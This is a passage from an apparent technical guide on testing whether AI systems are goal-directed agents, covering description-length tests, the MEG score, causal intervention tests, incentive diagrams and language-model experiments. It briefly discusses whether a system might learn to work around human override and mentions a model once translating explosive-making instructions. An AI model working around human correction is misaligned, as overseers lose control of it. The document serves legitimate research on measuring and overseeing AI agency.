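Dennett's own examples allow the same comparison outside the grid. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, whereas someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it takes that curve. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues add AlphaGo's policy network, which picks good Go moves without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than one of the network's mechanism, which would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights.

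The AlphaGo case raises a difficulty for deployed AI systems. The company that owns a network has the weights and can use them to predict the network's behaviour exactly, so a goal can never predict it better. The goal hypothesis can score better than the mechanism only if the test also penalises longer descriptions.

In the idealised version of the test, Orseau and colleagues do this by giving each device a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The outcome then depends on how much behaviour the tester observes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's weights take 16 million bits to write out, and that the best goal hypothesis leaves one bit of uncertainty about each move. At first, the goal gives by far the shorter description of the behaviour. After 16 million moves the two descriptions are about equally long, and from then on the weights give the shorter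 one, so the verdict changes from agent to device although the system has not changed. A tester can avoid this by comparing the goal only with simple mechanisms that people can understand, such as the similarity rule in the specification sheet, but the verdict then depends partly on which mechanisms the tester chooses.

Orseau and colleagues describe another problem with the idealised version. A program that combines a general-purpose planner with a goal is itself a device, and its description is longer than the goal's only by the length of the planner. The advantage of the agent hypothesis can therefore never exceed that fixed amount, however long the tester watches. They consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones, since planning takes a great deal of computing. But this scheme does not penalise agents for planning, so if every device can also be described as an agent, then everything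 may look like one. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal to correct this, but nothing about the system being tested determines how large these penalties should be.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues proposed MEG, a measure of the degree to which a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than chance. Orseau and colleagues instead compare the goal with a mechanism and give a probability. To apply MEG, the tester takes a goal and works out what behaviour to expect from a system that pursues it with a given amount of success. Many policies might achieve the same success, so MEG uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random. This choice adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

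For a single decision, this model gives action a in situation s the probability

> p(a | s) = exp(β · u(a, s)) / Σ exp(β · u(a′, s))

Here u(a, s) is the average utility that follows from the action, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β stands for how strongly the utility function governs the choice. At zero the model chooses at random, and as β grows the model chooses the best action more and more reliably. In a sequence of decisions, u also takes account of what the system can achieve later. The score is then

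> MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each one, and E is the average over the situations and actions that the system's actual policy produces. The tester tries every β and keeps the one that gives the best predictions.

The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utilities are +1 and −1 as before. The model's probability of this move is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, so this mouse gets only 28% of the maximum.

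A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can make scores for worse-than-random performance negative.

Multiplying the utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. If the system's actions cannot influence the target variable, the score is zero. The maximum possible score grows with the number of decisions and options. A system that picks one of 1,000 videos could score up to 6.91 on a single choice, ten times the mouse's maximum, so testers should not compare raw scores for different products.

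Because the score compares behaviour with chance, even a simple tool can score highly. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping the room near its setting. To separate a tool from an agent, the tester also needs to compare the goal with a rival explanation, such as the mechanism described in the specification sheet.

Often the tester has no exact goal in mind. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a tester suspects that a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but does not know in which direction. The tester then names a target variable, and MEG takes the highest score that any utility function over that variable can achieve. MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps with distant targets. If a system affects next month's viewing only through this week's viewing, and the tester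 has measured this week's viewing fully, the system must score at least as high for this week's viewing as for next month's. A tester can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term outcome, although this evidence cannot show whether the real goal is this week's viewing or next month's.

### Two experiments next to a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. Entering the goal square earns 10 points, entering a cliff square loses 10, and entering any other square loses 1. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system one square further up than its chosen move would take it.

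As behaviour approaches pure chance, no goal predicts it. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took a policy that makes the best move and had it move at random between 10% and 90% of the time. Measured against the true reward, goal-directedness fell from 2.4 at 10% to 0.20 at 50%, and to less than 0.01 from 70% onwards. When they used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function over the squares, the score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

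The true reward scores only 2.4, against 26.1 for a fitted utility function. A policy with no random moves scores 37.8 for a single goal square in the other experiment, so making 10% of moves random seems to remove most of the true reward's score. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones in the model, whereas these policies were as likely to blunder beside the cliff as anywhere else. A fitted utility function can avoid this problem by ignoring the cliff. A low score for the intended goal may therefore mean that the system's mistakes don't fit the model, even if it pursues that goal most of the time.

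The other experiment varied the difficulty of the task. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to a strip of two, three or four squares along the top row and down the last column, and scored an optimal policy each time.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
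| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The policy is optimal in every row, but the score for the true reward roughly halves as the goal gets bigger. Good performance is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing a goal when many policies would perform well. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decrease, although their figures rise slightly at the end, from 16.8 to 18.9. The score for the best-fitting goal stays high because the system always heads for the nearest part of the goal region. Reaching those particular squares is a harder goal than reaching any square in the region, and it predicts the same path more precisely. The test can therefore assign a system a narrower goal than its designers gave it.

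### How the score goes wrong

The most basic limit that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge is that their measure depends on choosing a suitable target. If a tester uses the system's own outputs as the target variable, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function always rewards exactly what the system does. They therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. A tester can spot this mistake by running the same test on something that is plainly a tool, such as the nightly deletion script, and checking whether it also gets the maximum score.

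The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that matters. Suppose a mouse always goes to the warmer end of the corridor, and the heater and the cheese are placed independently. The mouse scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for warmth, so a tester who never thought of warmth would report no goal. The warning sign is behaviour that is far from random but that none of the tested goals predicts. It might come from a mechanism without a goal, or from a goal missing from the list. The score may also depend on the level of detail, such as whether the tester records how much the mouse ate or only whether it ate.

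Scores also depend on the situations in which the tester observes the system. In another invented case, a mouse always finds the cheese in the light but moves at random in the dark. If 90% of the trials are in the light, it scores 0.49. If only 10% are, the same mouse scores 0.005. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move can take them to different parts of the environment. Testers can detect this by reporting the score separately for each kind of situation. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest measuring MEG after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, since a true goal should still predict behaviour when conditions change, but they leave that to future work.

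Computing MEG also requires knowing what would have happened if the system had acted differently, so the tester must be able to run other policies in the same environment. Logs can substitute for the system's own policy but not for these runs, and a misleading score computed from logs alone would look normal.

Computation also limits the test, because the algorithm has to work out the best prospects from every state for each candidate goal and each β. MacDermott and colleagues did this on a laptop for 40 squares, but they accept that it may be impossible for larger problems. An assistant writing a 100-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words chooses among 10^400 possible replies. The neural network that searches for the best-fitting goal can also get stuck before finding it, so its result is only a lower bound. In CliffWorld with a single goal square, the search found goals that scored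 34.3 on average, below the true reward's 37.8. A complete search that included the true reward would have scored at least 37.8. If a known goal scores higher than the best one found, or repeated searches disagree, the tester should assume that the search has fallen short.

### Whether any of these measures is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that repairs of this kind cannot make the measurement objective. Its central argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat later. In a corridor with one piece of cheese, all of these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. A tester could rule out some of them by swapping the cheese for another piece, but no finite set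 of experiments can rule out every alternative, because a goal can always be given another condition.

Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases are easier to answer. In the first, the corridor contains no cheese, so every policy scores zero for cheese. They conclude that all behaviours are equally directed at cheese, since zero is then also the highest possible score. But zero is the bottom of the scale, so the natural reading is that the test found no evidence of such a goal. In the second, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and they suggest that the verdict depends on how one draws the model. MEG is zero here too, because both moves lead to the same utility. The mouse might still want to reach the black hole, but its behaviour could never reveal this.

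MEG assumes a single decision-maker in an environment that does not reason about it. This assumption fails when there are two mice. If mouse A runs away from the cheese, mouse B has to decide whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may have anticipated B's reasoning. Models that drop the assumption exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The limitation matters in practice because many products deal with people who adapt to them.

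Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system instead does not help, because different internals can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since the tasks only involved separating clouds of points. The method they criticise, which Xu and Rivera proposed in 2024, also uses a network's activations as it runs, not the raw weights used in this experiment.

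Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system alone. Orseau and colleagues would probably accept this, since their subtitle is *A Relative Definition of Agency* and they call their result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who follows Dennett has to give up objective measurement altogether, but *True Believers* calls belief an objective phenomenon. On Dennett's account, whether someone can see the pattern depends on the observer, but the pattern exists even when an observer such as his Martian misses it.

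The choice of framework can reverse the verdict, but the disagreement narrows because observers have a reason to prefer frameworks that predict better. The triangle with two destinations is a device if agents must keep to one goal and an agent if they may change it. The framework that allows changes predicted the triangle's actual moves far better, scoring 30.30 against 92.14 (lower is better). Prediction cannot settle everything, because the mouse's goal can be described in many ways. But it leaves more doubt about which goal the mouse has than about whether its behaviour is organised around getting to the cheese, and classifying a product as a tool or an agent depends mainly on the second kind of question.

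Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in practice, provided that testers state their assumptions and apply the methods only in suitable settings. They would prefer to run systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for features such as persistence, though they acknowledge that these simulations will become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

### Consistency with beliefs and goals

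Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal workings are consistent with having beliefs and a goal, instead of comparing predictions of its behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows those workings. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world and must infer it from what it observes. To interpret a system as solving one, the observer matches each of the system's internal states to a set of beliefs about the hidden state of the world. Whenever an input arrives, the internal state must change so that the matching beliefs change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and the output must always be the best action for some reward, given those beliefs.

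Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. They interpret this number as the machine's confidence that a hidden condition is 1 rather than 2. From state 0.5, the machine outputs action 2, and if it then receives input 1, it moves to state 0.648. In their decision problem, starting from a confidence of 0.5, the hidden condition is 1 with probability 0.45 after action 2. Input 1 then arrives with probability 0.9 if the condition is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648, the same as the machine's new state. The other transitions also match Bayes' rule. The machine switches from action 1 to action 2 at state 0.1188, where Edward Sondik had earlier proved that switching is optimal.

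This test can be run without the real environment, because the beliefs only have to be consistent. A machine could pass even if its beliefs described a world quite unlike the one it is in. That removes one of MEG's practical problems, but a tester would learn little from the test about what a product is doing to its users. Biehl and Virgo also require exact Bayesian updating, which excludes systems that only approximate it. A large neural network is unlikely to meet such a strict condition.

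In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, without requiring knowledge of its internals. They treat the system as trying to bring about some success event at least once in the environment it believes it is in. The observer attributes the goal and the environment together, and one of their examples shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose a system's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to place X, where only action A would succeed again. Otherwise the move fails and takes it to place Y, where only action B succeeds. If the system cannot tell X from Y and needs only one success, it should always choose B, because its second action matters only if the first move failed. An observer who assumed that it wanted to succeed as often as possible would explain the same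 behaviour by concluding that it wrongly believed it was in Y.

McGregor and colleagues also prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, and that for any deterministic system there is a goal and an environment for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. They call this a "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, and name the test of Orseau and colleagues as one that has to overcome it. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart in this way.

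The theorem applies when the observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs. Orseau and colleagues allowed four goals in a known grid, and none of them fit a triangle running in circles. A goal that amounts to "do exactly this" also takes about as long to write down as the behaviour, so a tester who penalises length gains nothing by attributing it. A test is therefore still possible, but it can reject anything only because the tester limits the allowed goals and beliefs. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet identify which interpretations are natural or useful. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of what counts as a good decision for a system with limited memory and computing power.

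## The causal test: does the system adapt when its actions have different effects?

The intentional-stance test relies on whatever behaviour the system happens to show, but a tester can learn more by changing what the system's actions do and watching for a response. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size for a pipe blocks it as well as a purpose-made plug would, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

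Kenton and colleagues also use the rock as an objection to the agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues, which classifies a system as an agent when a goal gives a compact description of its behaviour. That test uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may classify a system as an agent when its behaviour fits a goal by accident. It would probably not classify a real rock as an agent, because the rule "stay put" is already as simple as a description can be. The objection is stronger for a complicated device whose responses happen to suit some goal.

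Their other objection concerns systems with very few options. If a system chooses only once between left and right, one bit is enough to record the choice, and describing a goal can't make that record shorter. Repeating the choice adds evidence slowly. Suppose a mouse always goes right. Under the counting rule from the balloon grid, adapted to two moves, the device mixture gives n right turns in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1). After 20 turns, even an agent hypothesis that predicted every move with certainty would be favored by only 21 to 1. Moving the cheese to the left and seeing whether the mouse follows it is much quicker, but it requires control over the mouse's surroundings, whereas the agent-or-device test can use recordings.

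### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

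The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables, which take a new value in every trial. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is. The mechanism for getting the cheese is how likely the cheese is to be on each side. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

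If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese either by moving as it chose when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

> 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. Changing either mechanism can reverse the result.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
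|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

An adapting mouse turns left when the chance of cheese on the right falls to 0.1, but only if it can learn about the change. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese in a single trial, even a clever mouse will run to the wrong side. The test therefore requires a mechanism intervention (a change in how one variable affects another) that the system can learn about and adapt to. Here, the experimenter would put the cheese on the left in most trials and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle.

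### Telling an end from a means

The mouse adapts both to the ice and to the placing of the cheese, but only the cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting causal links. For each variable that might be a goal, the procedure is as follows:

1. Hold all the other mechanisms fixed, vary this variable's mechanism, and see whether the system's policy changes.
2. If it does, stop the variable from affecting anything downstream, and vary its mechanism again. If the policy still changes, the variable matters to the system for its own sake.
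3. Stop the system's action from affecting anything downstream, and vary the mechanism once more. If the policy no longer changes, the system had been responding because of what its action brings about.

When a variable passes all three steps, Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow called a terminal edge from its mechanism to the system's policy. They label the variable a utility and the system's action a decision. Their algorithm repeats this for every pair of variables, so the tester does not have to say in advance which part of the diagram is the agent.

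To apply step 2 to the mouse's position, the experimenter gives out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so applying step 2 to it changes nothing, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. For step 3, the experimenter can make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes each way half the time whatever it chooses, as in the last row of the table. Moving the cheese then doesn't change which choice is better, and the mouse stops adapting. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex would keep doing so even on ice that made turning pointless, so step 3 would exclude it.

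Cutting the link between an action and its effect can give a less clear result with a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through a small grid described in text. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. In another, they removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The fall from 100% to 17% shows that the model picked up the key mainly to open the door. The remaining 17% could include ordinary mistakes, but the direction of the wrong moves suggests that the model was also drawn to the key itself. A tester who wants a yes-or-no verdict therefore has to decide how large a change in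 behaviour counts as adapting.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, with every decision and utility labelled and assigned to the right agent, if five assumptions hold:

- Decisions and utilities that are causally connected belong to a single agent, and each agent can affect at least one of its own utilities.
- After every intervention, each agent chooses the best policy available to it, given what the others do.
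- When two policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of downstream effects.
- The tester can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also report some that do not exist. The diagram has to include a utility, or a step on the way to it, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The tester also needs an intervention that changes which policy is best, and the system has to be able to respond to it. If any of these conditions is not met, the tester may overlook an agent.

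The test can give a false positive when the fourth assumption fails. Suppose a technician edits the nightly deletion script whenever the disk is nearly full. If a tester changes how much space each deletion frees, the technician will change the script's rule. If deletions stop having any effect, the technician may stop editing it. The script would appear to be deciding how to keep the disk clear, although the technician did all the adapting. The thermometer looked like a decision for the same reason when the analyst left out its blueprint.

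The assumption about ties matters for systems that behave partly at random. A random change of policy at step 2 can make a means look like an end, and at step 3 it can hide a real decision. A language model's replies often vary between runs, so a tester needs enough runs to distinguish adaptation from noise.

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that violate the first assumption. In the first, a robot has the same utility as the person it helps, and the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. Many assistants work in roughly this way. In the second, agent A's decision affects only agent B's utility, while B's decision affects both utilities. A can influence its own utility only through how B responds to A's policy, and the procedure mistakes A's decision and utility for ordinary variables.

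### Incentives that a diagram can show

A diagram can sometimes show what a system would gain by influencing before anyone builds the system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive for this purpose. They ask what would happen if the agent's action affected one variable differently while its effects on everything else stayed the same. If this could change the expected utility of every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. In symbols, for a variable X and some alternative action d, the condition is

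> E[U with X as it would be under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

For the mouse on ice, choosing right is optimal and gives an expected utility of 0.70. If the mouse still chose right but ended up where choosing left would have put it, its expected utility would be 0.30. The mouse therefore has an incentive to control its position. It has no incentive to control the cheese's location because it cannot affect it, although it would like to. It does affect its pawprints, but has no incentive to control them because they do not help it to eat.

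Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists. For example, when the ice sends the mouse each way half the time, the path is still there, but the incentive is gone. Everitt and colleagues add that the diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and that the analyst must already know the causal relationships.

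A system can also have an incentive without acting on it. The incentive depends on what an optimal policy would gain in a given environment, so even an untrained mouse that chooses at random has it. A developer can use the diagram to find incentives worth removing, but must observe the system to find out whether it has learned to act on them.

Kenton and colleagues found that the diagrams can mislead. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Their diagram has no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so they found no incentive to change those opinions. But the same diagram describes a system whose user model comes from data on people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, that model's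 predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Adding the mechanism variables to the diagram distinguishes the two systems. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the simpler diagrams only when no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism.

The method also explains the misleading diagram of the actor and critic that had led the researcher Paul Christiano to question this kind of incentive analysis. It identifies the actor and the critic as separate agents. The concept of an instrumental control incentive applies only to single agents, so the analyst must either treat the two as one agent or develop a version of the concept for several agents.

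A third confusion concerns systems whose actions people can override. Kenton and colleagues treat such a system's policy as a mechanism. Their diagram shows that the system cannot see whether people will override a particular action, but its policy can adapt to how they override its actions in general. An earlier diagram by Langlois and Everitt appeared to show the system finding out, before it chose an action, whether someone would override it. The difference matters for predicting whether a system will learn to work around human correction.

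### From incentive to intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, if that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have a reason to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, even if he foresaw that he would.

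People can also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and might keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. The formal definition therefore looks for a smallest set of outcomes that would make some alternative policy at least as good:

> E[U under the actual policy] ≤ E[U under the alternative, with those outcomes fixed as the actual policy would produce them]

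The definition also uses the smallest set of circumstances in which fixing the outcomes is enough to make another choice at least as good, which separates intended outcomes from lucky ones. When the mouse on ice chooses to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.675 by walking right to it, and with probability 0.025 by slipping left onto it. Choosing right is therefore worth 0.70, and choosing left is worth 0.30. If the cheese were guaranteed in the cases where the mouse would have walked right to it, choosing left would be worth 0.975, more than choosing right. If it were guaranteed only in the cases where the mouse would have slipped onto it, choosing left would be worth only 0.325. By this definition, the mouse intends to get the cheese by walking to it, but not by slipping onto it.

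This definition refers to the agent's own beliefs, which testers usually cannot inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which the tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system chooses an optimal policy after every intervention and switches only when it gains from switching. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility, as with an instrumental control incentive, so a diagram can rule out an intention but cannot establish one.

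Ward and colleagues illustrate the behavioural version with earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One system was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of it, the system still headed for the far end. Guaranteeing the coin had not changed its behaviour, so it had not been going there for the coin. Another system, trained with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the far end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

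### Adapting without retraining

The successful CoinRun system adapted without further training, because it could see where the coin was. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study what a system must have learned to adapt in general when it is told how its environment has changed but cannot practise in the changed environment. They prove that if the system chooses optimally after every change in a large enough set, then, for almost all environments, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its utility.

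An invented example shows how choices can reveal a model. A forecaster bets each day on rain or no rain and earns a point for being right. Without interference, it rains on 30% of days. An experimenter then forces rain on a randomly chosen share m of days and tells the forecaster what m is. The chance of rain becomes m + 0.3(1 − m), which passes one half when m is about 0.29. An observer who doesn't know the natural rate of rain can calculate it from the value of m at which the forecaster switches its bet. Richens and Everitt use switching points like this to recover the causal relationships too.

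If the system's choices fall slightly short of optimal, the reconstructed model is only slightly wrong, though it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally after such changes.

For classification, the range of changes a system can adapt to matters more than success with any one of them. A recommender that the company retrains every week can pass the causal test for a single change without a causal model, by counting which videos now get more viewing. A system that handles many unfamiliar changes from a description alone needs something much closer to a causal model. The theorem shows what causal knowledge an adaptable system has, but it doesn't show what the system pursues, because the same causal model could serve whatever objective someone gave it.

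The theorem also excludes tasks in which the system's decision affects its utility by changing the environment. That leaves out the mouse on ice and most of the products that people worry about. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such tasks. More recently, *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states that language-model agents mostly lack a model for predicting the consequences of their actions. Its experiments compare other kinds of learned model in artificial environments, so they do not measure how common this is among language-model agents. If the claim is true, such agents should pass the causal test for familiar changes and fail it for many unfamiliar ones.

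### A protocol for a deployed system

The following steps adapt the causal test to a product in use.

1. Take the boundary, the targets and the time to adapt from the specification sheet. Draw the chain of variables that leads from the system's actions to each target.
2. Choose a change that would make a different action better for the target, and write down the expected response. Raising the chance of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.95 would test nothing, because the mouse should go right in both cases.
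3. Make the change in every trial, by a route through which the system can learn of it. That might be the training logs for a retrained product, error messages for a scaffold, or text for a chatbot.
4. Run an unchanged copy alongside to measure drift and random variation, and stop anyone outside the boundary from adjusting either copy.
5. Wait for behaviour to settle and compare the copies. If the policy has changed as expected, repeat the comparison with the variable cut off from its effects, and then with the system's actions cut off from theirs.
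6. If the policy has not changed, find out why before calling the system a tool. The information may not have reached it, or, as Arghal and colleagues point out about behavioural tests in general, it may pursue the goal but lack the ability to succeed.

In a hypothetical example, a gym's system chooses whether to remind each member about a class by text or email. The gym retrains the system every week on its logs. The channel affects whether the member opens the reminder, which affects whether they come to the class. The tester makes texts arrive silently, which changes how often members open them. The invented figures below show the share of reminders the system sends by text once retraining has settled.

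| Condition | Texts arrive with a sound | Texts arrive silently |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else as usual | 70% | 35% |
| Staff also phone every member, so opening a reminder no longer affects attendance | 69% | 36% |
| A coin flip decides the channel, whatever the system chooses | 52% | 51% |

The system adapts when members open fewer reminders. It still adapts when opening a reminder cannot affect attendance, so opened reminders are a goal and not just a means of filling classes. It stops adapting when its choices have no effect, so it had been adapting because of their effects. On this evidence, it is an agent with respect to opened reminders. If the figures in the middle row had been about equal, opened reminders would have been only a means of filling classes.

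The gym might have assumed that the system was trying to increase attendance. The tester could check this too by keeping opening rates the same and changing which reminders lead people to attend, perhaps by offering a free drink to members who come after an email. If the system does not send more emails, the tester has found no sign that it pursues attendance.

### When the change arrives as a sentence

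A frozen language model can adapt within a conversation when someone tells it that its actions now have different effects. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell people about such changes in ordinary language, so it would be odd to disqualify a chatbot for learning in the same way. The tester can treat the model and the conversation together as the system. However, a sentence can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the effects of its actions.

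Ward and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their behavioural definition on GPT-4. They told the model to get the user to say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user had mentioned an apple. The apple is a useful control because mentioning it changes the user's message in a similar way without achieving the goal.

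Their test with French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, worked less well. GPT-4 translated the instructions into English on request, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the definition implies that the model translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once the user claimed to have that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A control could help here too, in which the user instead mentions having read about C-4 in a novel. If the model still refused, the name alone would probably explain the refusal.

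Even a sentence with no new information can redirect a model. In an experiment on a grid task, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's written reasoning at 240 points and added one sentence, which either claimed that the model's second-choice move was correct, supported its first choice, or named no move. The grid never changed. The sentence favoring the second choice redirected the model more easily when its first choice was less probable, with a rank correlation of −0.42. A tester who announces a change and recommends a new action in the same sentence therefore cannot tell whether the model responded to the change or to the recommendation.

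One solution is to vary the instruction and the consequence separately. In a hypothetical test, a model has to press button A or B to change the brightness of a lamp. The table shows what a system that responds to consequences should do.

| Instruction | Told that A brightens the lamp and B dims it | Told that the wires have since been swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Make the lamp brighter | Press A | Press B |
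| Make the lamp dimmer | Press B | Press A |

Reading down a column shows whether the model follows a new instruction, and reading across a row shows whether it responds to a new consequence. A model that treats "swapped" as a cue to press B will give the right answer in the top row and the wrong one in the bottom row. The tester can also add a harmless sentence of similar length, such as one saying that someone has repainted the wires, which should not change the model's choice. If the tester says that the lamp is unplugged, the buttons no longer have any effect on it, so further statements about the wires should not affect the choice either.

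An even better test lets the model press a button and see the result, so the tester doesn't have to tell it what changed. In a product with a scaffold, ordinary error messages can provide this feedback. The tester should also use many unfamiliar arrangements, since the model may have read many puzzles about swapped wires. A model that passes all these checks is an agent with respect to the brightness it was asked for, but the result gives no reason to think that it has any goal for the lamp when nobody has asked.

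Some researchers want to intervene on the goal itself as well as on its surroundings. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. For the lamp, a researcher would look for where the model represents the requested brightness, change that representation but not the instruction, and check whether the model presses the other button.

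## Behavioural tests made for language models

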